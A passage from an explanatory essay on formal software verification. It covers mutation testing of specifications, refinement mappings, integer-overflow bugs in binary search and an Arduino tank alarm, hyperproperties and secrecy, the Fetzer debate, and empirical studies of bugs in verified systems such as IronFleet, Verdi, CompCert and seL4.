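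| Input | Proposed output | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | accepts | rejects |
| 2, 1 | 5, 7 | rejects | accepts |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | accepts | accepts |

All three outputs are wrong. The disagreements show that Team A forgot about repeated items and Team B forgot about the values. But the comparison misses the last case, in which a 1 has turned into a 2, because both specifications allow that output.

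Rewriting an informal description in formal notation can also provide the second opinion. After an Airbus A320 overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993, killing two people, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin rewrote the flight crew manual's description of the braking systems this way. This helped to identify ambiguities and gaps in the description.

### Breaking the code on purpose

In *mutation testing*, a tool makes a small change to a correct program, producing a *mutant*, and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes, the specification allows the changed behaviour. Programmers invented the technique in the 1970s to find weaknesses in test suites, and hardware engineers later used it on formal specifications.

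Ji's introductory example is a function that adds one to every number in a list. The specification requires each number in the result to be one more than the number at the same position in the input. A mutant that also deletes the last item before returning the list still satisfies this specification, because every remaining number is right. The mutant fails if the specification also requires the result to have the same length as the input.

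Mutants can also reveal choices that a specification deliberately leaves open. Insertion sort puts each item in its place by moving larger items out of the way. A mutant that also moves equal items reverses their order, but it still satisfies both Ordered and Rearranged. Only someone who knows whether equal items must keep their original order can tell whether the reversal matters.

Ji and Meng Xu built FAST (Fuzzing-Assisted Specification Testing), a tool that uses the program's ordinary tests to help with this decision. They reason that the specification, the code and the tests all derive from the same requirements, ideally through different people, so all three are less likely to contain the same mistake. FAST makes changes such as replacing a plus with a minus, altering a constant or swapping the two branches of a condition, then runs both the prover and the tests on the mutant.

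| Proof | Tests | What FAST infers |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fail | The specification has a mistaken gap |
| Passes | Pass, and they cover the changed code | The gap is intentional |
| Passes | Pass, but do not cover the changed code | A person has to decide |
| Fails | Pass | The tests may be incomplete |
| Fails | Fail | Nothing, since this is the expected result |

Inferring that a gap is intentional seems less reliable than inferring that it is a mistake, because a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does.

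Ji applied FAST to two systems whose specifications came from dedicated experts in formal methods. One was the Diem Payment Network, a payment system with about 2,000 lines of core code in a language designed for verification. FAST found 404 places to make a change, few enough to try them all. Sixteen of the resulting mutants passed the proof, and 13 of these revealed real omissions in the specification, which the developers repaired. Of the other three, one behaved exactly like the original program, and two each changed one of two numbers whose product had to be zero. The product stayed zero because the other number was still zero, and the specification deliberately allowed such changes.

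The most serious omission concerned a counter that increases by one after each transaction from an account. A mutant added zero instead, and the proof still passed. Without the increase, an attacker might be able to resubmit an old transaction. One of the ordinary tests did check the counter, so FAST could classify the gap as a mistake without human help.

The other system was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. There were 6,772 places to make changes, too many to try every combination, so FAST kept mutants that caused fewer verification errors than their predecessors, or new kinds of error, and changed them further. In 72 hours it found 348 mutants that passed the proof. Ji examined 22 of them, prioritizing those that failed the tests, and counted 21 gaps. When Ji wrote the thesis, the developers had acknowledged the reports but not yet released fixes.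 Because the sample was not random, it can't be used to estimate how many of the other 326 mutants reveal mistakes.

One of the s2n mutants reversed a check that a pointer was valid. The altered program could crash, yet it passed both the proof and the tests. Another mutant needed two changes at once to remove a check that a block of memory was valid before the program overwrote it with zeros.

FAST misses gaps for several reasons. It cannot try every mutant of a large program. It also needs an automatic prover, and proofs about loops often depend on invariants written for the original code. A mutant may fail verification only because an invariant no longer fits, even though the specification allows the change. Finally, FAST can only mutate existing code. If the developers forgot to check that a user has permission to make a payment, and the specification's authors forgot it too, FAST has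 no check to mutate and misses the gap.

### Does the checking ever end?

All these methods compare the specification with something else: an expected consequence, an example, another specification or a set of tests. Someone had to write that too, and may have made a mistake. Checking it would require yet another statement, which would itself need checking. Proof cannot end this regress, so at some point a person has to judge, without a further formal standard, that an answer is the one they wanted.

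But the checks replace a hard judgement about a formula with easier ones about particular cases. Many people who could not say whether Ordered and Rearranged define sorting correctly can say at once that an empty list is not a sorted version of 3, 1. The checks work less well when the cases themselves are unclear. If nobody has decided whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight, there is no settled intent for the specification to match until someone decides.

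Independent checks also make it less likely that a mistake goes unnoticed. If two teams each have a one in ten chance of overlooking a condition, and their oversights are unrelated, both will overlook it one time in a hundred. If the second team learns the task from the first team's document, the chance that both overlook it may be close to one in ten. The same problem can arise when one author, whether a person or a language model, writes both specifications.

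Ji's results show how far real projects can fall short of independence. Diem's original tests were written separately from the specification, yet they rejected only 4 of the 13 mutants that exposed real omissions in it. They rejected 4 more after the developers added new testing infrastructure, and the other 5 changed code that the tests did not cover. For s2n, 6 of the 21 mutants that Ji counted as gaps passed the tests, although the selection had favoured mutants that failed them. A person still had to examine each case, and knew where to look only because the proof had passed on code that the tool had altered.

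## When does a property proved of a mathematical model hold of the code?

Even if a specification captures the intended behaviour and a model of the program has been proved to satisfy it, the code may do things that the model never does. The proved property also holds of the code if every observable behaviour of the code is also a behaviour of the model, a relation called *refinement*.

### Refinement as inclusion

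An outside observer sees only part of each state in a run, such as the messages a program sends or the numbers it displays. Let Obs(A) be the set of observable runs of an abstract system A, and Obs(C) the same for a more concrete system C. Then C refines A if

Obs(C) ⊆ Obs(A)

Let φ be a property of observable runs, again treated as a set. Suppose every observable run of A has φ, so Obs(A) ⊆ φ. Every observable run of C is also an observable run of A, so Obs(C) ⊆ φ.

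This is the same argument used to apply theorems about greatest common divisors to the programs that compute them, but with whole runs instead of input-output pairs. It works for both safety and liveness properties. Engineers can also chain refinements. If D refines C and C refines A, then D refines A, so they can get from an abstract design to a program in several small steps.

Two runs can look different and still count as the same. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, give the example of a clock that displays the hour. If the clock also displays minutes, it changes only the minutes for 59 steps between changes of the hour. A specification that required the hour to change at every step would exclude this clock for no good reason. Lamport and Merz therefore ignore steps that leave the hour unchanged, which they call *stuttering* steps.

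The proof above is short because it assumes the inclusion. For the inclusion to hold between a model and real code, the following must be true:

- **The observations match.** Suppose a specification says that a register starts at −3, and an implementation says that it starts with the bits 1111100. Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, point out that nobody can tell whether these agree without knowing how the bits represent integers. Those seven bits mean −3 in one's complement notation, −4 in two's complement and 124 if there are no negative numbers.
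- **The inputs stay in the assumed range.** If the model covers only inputs from 0 to 1,023, the inclusion says nothing about runs of the code with other inputs.
- **The model includes every behaviour of the code.** Crashes, overflows and endless loops all count. A single missing run breaks the inclusion, and it may be the run that violates φ.

A model that includes all of the code's behaviours and some extra ones is safer than a model that omits some. If φ holds for every behaviour of the larger model, it also holds for the code. If φ fails, it may fail only in runs that the code cannot produce, in which case the verifier raises a false alarm.

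### Comparing states instead of runs

A program may have infinitely many runs, each of them infinitely long. Abadi and Lamport describe how to prove inclusion by examining single states and single steps. Their method uses a *refinement mapping*, a function f that assigns an abstract state to each concrete state, such that:

- f leaves the observable part of the state unchanged;
- if s is an initial state of C, then f(s) is an initial state of A;
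- if C can step from s to t, then either A can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).

This is enough because applying f to each state in any run of C produces a run of A that looks the same from outside. The sequence begins in an initial state of A, and each move in it either is a step of A or repeats the previous state.

A system that never takes a step also meets these conditions, so they establish only safety. If A also has a liveness requirement, f must map every run of C to a run that satisfies that requirement. This condition is harder to check because it concerns whole runs.

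Lamport and Merz illustrate the method with a system that receives integers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. The specification keeps a count and a total, which it updates when it produces an output. The implementation keeps a list of everything it has received. With the inputs 3 and −2, the states correspond as follows:

| Event | Implementation's list | Count and total assigned by f | Output |
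|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Receive 3 | 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Produce output | 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Receive −2 | 3, −2 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Produce output | 3, −2 | 2 and 1 | 1/2 |

When f computes the count and total from the list, it has to leave out the last number until the system has produced the next average. The list grows when a number arrives and the specification's count does not, so f can't always use the length and sum of the whole list.

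Even with this choice, the condition on steps does not hold for every state. The formula for a single step allows the list to contain something other than a number, and then its sum is undefined. Lamport and Merz explain that the condition has to hold only for states the implementation can reach. The proof therefore needs an invariant, here that the list contains only integers, as Hoare's proof of the division program needed one for its loop.

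### When does a refinement mapping exist?

If there is a refinement mapping from C to A, then C refines A. The converse is false, and Abadi and Lamport describe three ways it can fail.

The abstract system A may keep information that the concrete system C discards. Suppose A keeps an ever-growing clock value and displays only its last bit, while C simply alternates between 0 and 1. Their outputs look identical, but nobody can recover the full clock value from its last bit. Adding a *history variable* to C solves this by recording past events without affecting what C does.

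The abstract system may also make a choice earlier than it needs to. Suppose A picks ten random values and then displays them one by one, while C picks each value when it displays it. Halfway through, A's state contains five values that C has not yet chosen. Abadi and Lamport introduced the *prophecy variable* for such cases, which holds a prediction of C's future choices, again without changing C's observable behaviour.

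Finally, the abstract system may take more steps than the concrete one. For example, two clocks may both display hours and minutes, while the abstract clock counts every second and the concrete clock advances ten seconds at a time. The concrete clock then changes the minute after six steps instead of sixty, so it needs an extra variable that adds steps in which only that variable changes.

Their main theorem, from 1988, shows that these additions are enough under certain conditions. If C refines A, then one can add a history variable and a prophecy variable to C so that a refinement mapping to A exists, provided that:

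- C's liveness requirement does not rule out any finite stretch of behaviour that its step rules allow;
- for any finite stretch of A's observable behaviour, there are only finitely many possibilities for A's internal states;
- whenever A forbids a complete run, one can tell from the run's observable part together with some finite portion of the whole run.

The second condition fails in an example where C counts up from 0 and eventually stops. A does the same, but it first picks a natural number y and decreases it at each step, so it cannot count past the number it picked. The two systems have the same observable runs. A prophecy variable for C would have to guess y from infinitely many possibilities. Abadi and Lamport's definition does not allow this, because such a guess could change which runs are possible.

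Lamport and Merz deal with this example differently. Every run of C stops, so its count x never exceeds some number n. For each n, setting y = n − x gives a refinement mapping for the runs in which x never exceeds n. Together, these mappings cover all of C's runs.

A generalisation of this idea removes all three conditions, given a sufficiently expressive language. But Lamport and Merz say that it "defeats the purpose of refinement mappings", because it puts an entire run into a single constant and so brings back the reasoning about whole runs that the mappings were meant to avoid. They also say they were never able to use the original prophecy variables on realistic examples, and they propose a more convenient kind. The theorems show that a mapping exists, but people still have to find it, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the code departs from the model.

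### Binary search and the size of an integer

Binary search looks for an item in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain it. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program had a bug. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had contained the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

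The bug is in the line that finds the middle of the remaining range:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

For ideal integers, (low + high) / 2 always lies between low and high if low ≤ high. But a 32-bit integer in Java cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. Suppose low and high are both 1,500,000,000. Their sum should be 3,000,000,000, but it wraps to 3,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648, when the midpoint should be 1,500,000,000. Java stops with an error when the program uses this result as an array position, because arrays have no negative positions. In C the consequences are unpredictable.

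In an actual search, the overflow would come sooner. If high is 1,500,000,000 and the item is in the upper half, low is 750,000,001 on the second pass, and low + high is too large.

The argument for binary search needs the midpoint to lie between low and high. This is always true of ideal integers but can fail when machine integers wrap around, so the program has runs that its model lacks. Hoare's proof of his division program avoids this problem because it uses only axioms that also hold for finite machine arithmetic.

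Restricting the inputs would restore the inclusion. Bloch says the bug can appear in arrays of 2³⁰ elements (roughly a billion) or more, but an array of exactly 2³⁰ elements is still safe. Inside the loop, low and high are each at most 2³⁰ − 1, so their sum is at most 2³¹ − 2, one below the limit. With one more element, the sum can overflow.

It is better to repair the code:

```
mid = low + (high − low) / 2
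```

Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference high − low fits in the same 32 bits. Adding half of it to low gives a number no larger than high, so nothing overflows and the result equals the ideal midpoint. This line therefore agrees with the model for every array the machine can index.

Bloch also proposed a fix for C, which later had to be corrected. It added low and high as signed integers and then treated the sum as unsigned, which gives the right answer on a machine where signed sums wrap around. A reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a compiler need not produce that answer. The corrected version converts both numbers to unsigned integers before adding them.

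Bloch rightly concludes that programmers must test programs as well as prove them correct. But Bentley did test his program, and ordinary tests would miss this bug because they do not use arrays with a billion elements. A proof that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the faulty line.

### An alarm that fails on a smaller processor

The same source code can be right on one device and wrong on another. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) studied programs for industrial controllers, small computers that repeat a cycle of reading their sensors, running a program once and setting their outputs. Some cheap controllers use Arduino boards, on which an ordinary integer has 16 bits and so cannot exceed 32,767.

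In one example, a sensor measures the level in a tank as a number from 0 to 1,023. The program converts the reading to a percentage and raises an alarm at 80%. The property to prove is that the alarm is on whenever the reading is at least 819. The verifier ESBMC proves this with 32-bit integers, but with 16-bit integers it finds a counterexample at a reading of 898, when the tank is about 88% full. The program multiplies 898 by 100, and the result, 89,800, wraps to 24,264. The program converts that to 23%, so the alarm stays off.

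The alarm can't go off at any reading, not just the one in the counterexample, because no 16-bit product exceeds 32,767, which corresponds to 32%.

The model also needs realistic inputs, not just the correct word size. Dantas and colleagues checked 123 programs written by other people for overflow at 16 bits, without restricting the inputs. ESBMC reported 54 of them as unsafe. In a typical case, a program subtracted 5 from an input, and ESBMC's counterexample used an input of −32,764, which no sensor on the board can produce. When they limited inputs to the range from 0 to 1,023, all 54 alarms disappeared.

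ESBMC's verdict on the 54 programs changed from "unsafe" to "unknown", which does not mean that they are safe. The number of programs it could prove free of overflow remained at 32. The false alarms are a failure of precision in the usual terminology, though Dantas and colleagues describe them as a failure of soundness "in practice".

Limiting the inputs could, however, make the verifier unsound. Dantas and colleagues treat every integer input as a sensor reading from 0 to 1,023. If an input comes from a more precise sensor or from a network, the code has runs that the model leaves out, and the verifier may miss a real overflow. They acknowledge this. Their proof that the model includes every state the device can reach assumes that the description of the board is correct, and they did not run the programs on physical boards.

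Their results also suggest that defects like the one in the tank alarm are rare in this type of code. The verdict changed with the word size only in test programs they had written to show the effect, and in none of the other 123. Most of those 123 use simple on-off logic, timers and small sums. Programs that scale sensor readings are more likely to have such defects.

### What refinement can lose

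A refinement may have fewer runs than its specification. This preserves any property that every run must satisfy, but it may violate a requirement that depends on which runs are possible.

Suppose a system holds a secret bit and outputs a public bit. The specification allows either output, whatever the secret is. A program that simply outputs the secret behaves as follows:

| Secret | Output | Specification | Program |
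|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | allows it | can do it |
| 0 | 1 | allows it | never does it |
| 1 | 0 | allows it | never does it |
| 1 | 1 | allows it | can do it |

The specification allows everything the program does, so the program refines it. But anyone who sees the program output 1 knows that the secret is 1. In a system that had all four combinations of secret and output, an output of 1 would leave both secrets possible.

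Secrecy here means that any output that can occur with one secret can also occur with the other. No single run can violate this requirement, because a run with secret 1 and output 1 is possible both in the leaky program and in a system that keeps the secret. The two differ in which other runs are possible.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named such requirements *hyperproperties* in a paper of that title. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its runs is one of those sets. Besides secrecy, hyperproperties can express service level agreements, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs.

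Refinement preserves a hyperproperty if the hyperproperty is *subset-closed*, meaning that whenever a set of runs satisfies it, so does every subset. Ordinary properties are subset-closed because removing runs cannot make a remaining run violate them. Secrecy is not, because removing two of the four combinations in the table can reveal the secret.

Security researchers call this the *refinement paradox*. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that the name may be an overstatement, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. The confusion arises because "the output may be 0 or 1" can mean that the programmer may choose either value, as refinement assumes, or that the output must remain unpredictable, as secrecy requires.

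The problem also arises in realistic code. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a *concurrent stack*, a data structure that several parts of a program can use at the same time. The concurrent stack refines a simple stack whose operations each happen in a single step. In a program that uses the simple stack, no way of scheduling the parts can guarantee that a particular public variable ends up equal to a secret one. When the concurrent stack replaces the simple one, some way of scheduling them can, although every run still looks like a run of the original program.

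### Preserving secrecy

One remedy is to remove the choice from the specification. If the specification requires the output to be 0 whatever the secret is, the leaky program no longer refines it. More generally, a specification can require any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. Any two runs of a refinement are also runs of the specification, so the refinement meets the same requirement.

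This stricter requirement is a *safety hyperproperty*, meaning that any violation can be shown with finitely many finite runs. Here, two runs that disagree are enough. According to CPS-VO's *Verification of Hyperproperties* (2015), a research project summary, Clarkson showed that refinement can be used with safety hyperproperties.

The requirement covers only what is observable in the model. Suppose the program outputs 0 when the secret is 0 and loops forever when it is 1. If the model includes only finished runs, every output is 0 and reveals nothing about the secret, but an observer who waits long enough can guess it. The model has to include the absence of output as an observation, and also running time if an attacker can measure it.

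*Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) notes that suitable deterministic specifications may be hard to find, because leaving choices open is useful in the intermediate steps of refinement.

Another remedy is to prove that the compiler preserves security. Ordinary compiler correctness guarantees refinement, which does not preserve every hyperproperty. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) states that a compiler preserves all hyperproperties exactly when each program has the same set of behaviours before and after compilation. Preserving all hyperproperties requires the sets to be equal because "the set of behaviours is exactly this one" is itself a hyperproperty. The source program satisfies it, so the compiled program must too.

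Such a compiler would have very little freedom. As *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) points out, it could not replace a scheduler that chooses freely between tasks with one that always makes the same choice. Researchers therefore also look for conditions that protect particular kinds of secrecy. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) describes one for programs that start with some public and some secret variables. If two runs of the compiled program correspond to two runs of the source program, the compiled runs must have equal public variables at the start exactly when the source runs do, and likewise at the end. An observer who compares final results can therefore learn no more from the compiled program than from the source program.

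This condition covers only the beginning and end of a run. When several programs run in parallel, one may be able to observe another's intermediate states. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that refinement can hide these states from the proof, so techniques designed for one program at a time can miss leaks between programs.

### Connecting the model to the code

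People can connect a model to code by proof, by generating one from the other, or by testing one against the other.

| Method | What people do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Write the code and prove that it refines the model | Every run of the code matches the model, if the proof's assumptions hold |
| Generation | Use a tool to translate the model into code, or the reverse | The same, if the tool translates correctly |
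| Testing | Run the code and compare the results with the model | The code and the model agree on the runs tested |

The seL4 developers chose proof for their kernel, but the newsletter article *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* considers both proof and code generation too expensive for most companies, because they require a specification much closer to the code. In its example, a few lines specify a program that takes a value from a queue and adds it to a total, but the code must also connect to the queue, store the total and keep logs. The specification may also describe faults in the environment, such as a queue that delivers the same message twice, which the program has to handle but doesn't need code to cause.

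Code generation replaces a proof about each program with trust in one tool. Developers can verify the tool, as they did with the compiler CompCert. But even a perfect translation preserves the program's mistakes. Dantas and colleagues observe that a verified translator would not have prevented the tank alarm's overflow, because it results from the program's own arithmetic at the board's word size.

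Testing takes less work, and tools can do much of it automatically. The database company MongoDB used a tool to explore all the reachable states in a specification of one of its algorithms, and turned the results into about 5,000 tests. Its developers ran them on two versions of the algorithm written in different programming languages. This worked partly because the algorithm was deterministic, so each test had one right answer. The developers still had to write a lot of custom code.

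Random tests can cover more cases. McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, used them to compare his company's workflow software with a formal specification of it. The 188th random input revealed a bug that the existing tests had missed. McCann reports no disagreements over more than 70,000 random sequences, presumably after he fixed the bug. If the sequences were independent, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 23,000 such sequences would cause a disagreement (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). A refinement proof would cover every sequence, but this limit does not apply to sequences that the random generator rarely produces, which real users or attackers may produce often.

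Tests also need a stand-in for the outside world, and that stand-in can be wrong in the same way as the code. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) examined the payment software he had built for his own restaurant. He recorded 101 steps of the running code and checked that his model reproduced every one. When he removed a rule from the model, the comparison detected the omission. An exhaustive search of the model's states then helped him identify seven gaps in how the software handled failures, and he reproduced three of them in the real code.

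But all 101 recordings came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's system. When Dubray sent one request to the company's own test system, the response had a different format from the one his code expected. As a result, a set of recovery procedures could never run against the real service. The emulator used the same wrong format as the code, so further tests with it could not have revealed the mistake.

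## Can a proof about a program say anything about a running machine?

Programs run on physical machines, which can overheat, lose power or contain a faulty chip. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that no mathematical proof can guarantee what such a machine will do. The computing journal that published the article received many angry letters about it. A year later the logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, explained the dispute to mathematicians and tried to calm it.

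### Fetzer's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematical proof can give certainty, but only about abstract objects.
2. A program that a machine can execute is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
3. People can know how a physical system will behave only through experience, and such knowledge is always uncertain.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

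Fetzer accepted proofs about algorithms, which he regarded as abstract. Three of his critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, included in their summary of his position the further conclusion that people have little to gain and much to lose by trying to guarantee the reliability of programs. According to Barwise, Fetzer called the summary reasonable, as long as it attributed the aim of guaranteeing performance to the supporters of verification. But the further conclusion doesn't follow from the four steps. An engineer's calculations are worth doing even though they cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand.

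Fetzer argued mainly against Hoare, who had written in 1969 that people can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, complained in a letter that Barwise had quoted this sentence without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring the words does not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean the actual surroundings of a program or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's argument applies only in the first sense. Hoare had also made his conclusion conditional on the compiler and the hardware.

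### An earlier argument about who checks the proofs

Fetzer's argument would apply even to a flawless proof. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had asked why anyone should believe a proof about a program.

De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof gradually. Colleagues listen to it, referees read it, and other people restate the theorem, generalise it and use it. Even so, errors can survive for a long time. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found a fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese team once published contradictory results about the same object, and neither could find a mistake in the other's proof. The Japanese team gave way only after a third group supported the American result. De Millo and colleagues concluded that verification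 was bound to fail, because proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to read in this way.

Fetzer thought they had confused proofs with the sketches of proofs that mathematicians publish. A computer can check every step of a fully formal proof, however dull. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that people in the field had expected from the start to need such checking.

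The checker itself also has to be checked. McCarthy argued that because one checker serves many proofs, it is worth examining very carefully. He also thought its bugs were unlikely to make it wrongly confirm its own correctness. But even a perfect checker can't determine whether the specification and the assumptions are the right ones. People still have to read those, so De Millo and colleagues' point about scrutiny applies there.

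### If the machine behaves as modelled

Most replies to Fetzer treat the result of verification as conditional. If the machine behaves like the model, any property φ proved of the model also holds of the machine. This is the refinement argument, with a physical machine as the more concrete system. Whether the machine behaves like the model is an empirical question. Barwise points out that people who apply mathematics can rarely prove that a model fits, though they can have good evidence that it does. He uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it represents.

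The conditional also limits how much the uncertainty matters. If the chance that a machine departs from its model today is one in a million, then the chance that it violates φ today is at most one in a million. It may be lower, because a departure might not affect φ.

Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a physical logic gate is so similar to the corresponding mathematical function that Fetzer's objection hardly matters. They said that denying any connection between the gate and the function would mean denying that physical science is possible. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes a similar comparison with physics, where theorems about mathematical models lead to testable predictions.

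These replies work well for processors, because their designers know in detail how a processor is meant to behave. Barwise was less confident about everything around the processor. A model of an air traffic control system, for example, may have to cover its users' beliefs, wishes and physical abilities. He thought modelling a computer or the solar system was easy by comparison.

McCarthy dealt with this problem by separating two kinds of specification, on the analogy of the difference between commanding someone to do something and getting them to do it. Suppose a program controls landings at an airport:

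- Its *illocutionary* specification concerns its inputs and outputs, for example that it clears a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway.
- Its *perlocutionary* specification is that the planes land safely. This also depends on working sensors and radios, pilots who obey, and the absence of planes that don't use the system.

Jackson later made much the same distinction between a machine's specification and the customer's requirement. McCarthy thought one could prove that a program meets the second kind of specification only within a mathematical theory of pilots and planes. Someone would then have to check whether real pilots and planes fit the theory.

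Paulson says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets people abandon testing altogether. McCarthy came close to that view when he described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test programs on individual cases. But he also listed five ways a verified program can still fail: the machine may break, its manual may describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker may be faulty, or the specification may not express what the customer wanted.

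### Two attempts to refute Fetzer outright

Peter Ladkin offered a counterexample to Fetzer's claim, using the specification "the system does not both have and lack the property P". Ladkin's example of a system was his fridge, but every system meets this specification, and the proof takes one line of logic.

This refutes the claim that no proof can establish anything about a physical object. However, a fridge without a plug also meets the specification. Likewise, if a proof uses no facts about the particular machine, its conclusion has to hold for every possible machine, including broken ones, so it cannot rule out anything a machine might do.

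Selmer Bringsjord argued that Fetzer refuted himself, like someone who uses a rule of inference to argue that the rule is invalid. The objection has some force, because Fetzer reached a sweeping conclusion about physical computers by reasoning alone. But he could retreat to the weaker claim that a proof about a program does not by itself guarantee how a machine will behave. That claim is about what follows from what, and his argument does not rule out establishing such claims by reasoning. Bringsjord himself accepted that physical causes are unreliable and called this a "seminal insight".

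Any informative conclusion about a running machine needs at least one premise about that machine, which a proof about the program doesn't supply. Turner makes a similar distinction between mathematical and empirical correctness. This alone doesn't justify Fetzer's pessimism about the value of verification, which also depends on how often the premises about the machine turn out to be false.

It also depends on what people claim to have proved. Avra Cohn, a colleague of Paulson's at Cambridge, worked on proofs about the VIPER microprocessor and published a critique of exaggerated claims in 1989. A modest claim about a chip like VIPER is that a detailed formal description of its design correctly implements a more abstract one. The inflated claim that the chip is correct also requires the detailed description to match the silicon and the abstract one to match what buyers need. Paulson prefers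 Cohn's critique to Fetzer's because she avoided philosophy and focused on claims that overstated what people had verified. Her criticism is also easier to act on, since a buyer can ask which two descriptions the proof compares.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several computers, which exchange messages to keep the copies consistent. The rules for these messages, called the protocol, are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

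The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16. They read the code and the specifications, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They also used a *fuzzer*, a tool that runs a program with many unusual inputs or conditions. Their fuzzer duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports from the operating system.

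| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects the verified part of a program to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 bugs in this layer made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for instance, treated each client request as if it had arrived whole, and crashed when it received only part of one. Chapar was written for a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one.

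Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if communication behaves as their model assumes. This conditional reading of the proof is correct, but Chapar used a kind of communication that doesn't satisfy the condition, so its users did not get the guarantee. The developers suggested several fixes, including a different way of sending messages.

IronFleet's specification caused a disagreement about intent. To demonstrate a gap in it, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer recognised duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification, although it might now add one to a counter twice when a client asked once. The developers answered that they already knew about the omission and that the consistency standard, as they understood it, did not include this requirement. They added a code comment to make this limit clear.

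The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar's users. An assertion repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it, so it could never fail. This vacuous satisfaction would have hidden the inconsistency that the assertion was meant to detect.

One of the tool bugs contradicts McCarthy's guess about overconfident checkers. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, stopped reading at the verifier's message that it had found no errors and missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. It therefore accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover crashed because the developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. In the third case, a user who interrupted the verifier could see a report that the files had passed. None of these bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

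Verified code can still crash. Verdi's tools generated a function from verified code that built a list by calling itself repeatedly. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function on another server ran out of stack, the memory that keeps track of unfinished calls. The proof did not account for stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this bug in the shim layer, attributing it to the environment in which the verified code runs.

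They found no protocol bugs. By contrast, a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, verification seems to have helped with exactly the part it covered, where an error can survive only if another error in the specification or the verifier hides it.

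Fonseca and colleagues then built PK, a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It runs the shim layer without the verified code, tests it under difficult conditions, alters programs to see whether the proof still passes, and gives the verifier false statements that it should reject. It misses the stack overflow, the faulty assertion and the interrupted verifier. Since they designed PK after finding these bugs, the 13 detections do not show how well it would work on a new system. They also left the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware out of the study, which partly explains why the bugs they found cluster around the verified code.

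### What remains to be tested in CompCert and seL4

CompCert's theorem covers the translation of a C program into assembly language. If the compiler succeeds and the C program has a well-defined meaning, every behavior of the assembly program is one the C program allows. People still have to trust the proof checker, the tools that turn CompCert into a running program, and the code that reads the source and prints the result.

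In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs and looks for compilers that crash or disagree about the results. Fonseca and colleagues report a total of more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an article about a different verified program, reports that Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, though there were some in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. If CompCert had been no more reliable than the other compilers, one would expect errors in the optimisation passes too.

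Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of his colleagues, what people still had to test in the seL4 kernel. Klein listed:

- code in the verified kernel that the proofs take for granted;
- configurations of the kernel that the proofs do not cover;
- whether the kernel's interface is what its designers intended;
- performance and other properties that involve time;
- how the kernel works with other software.

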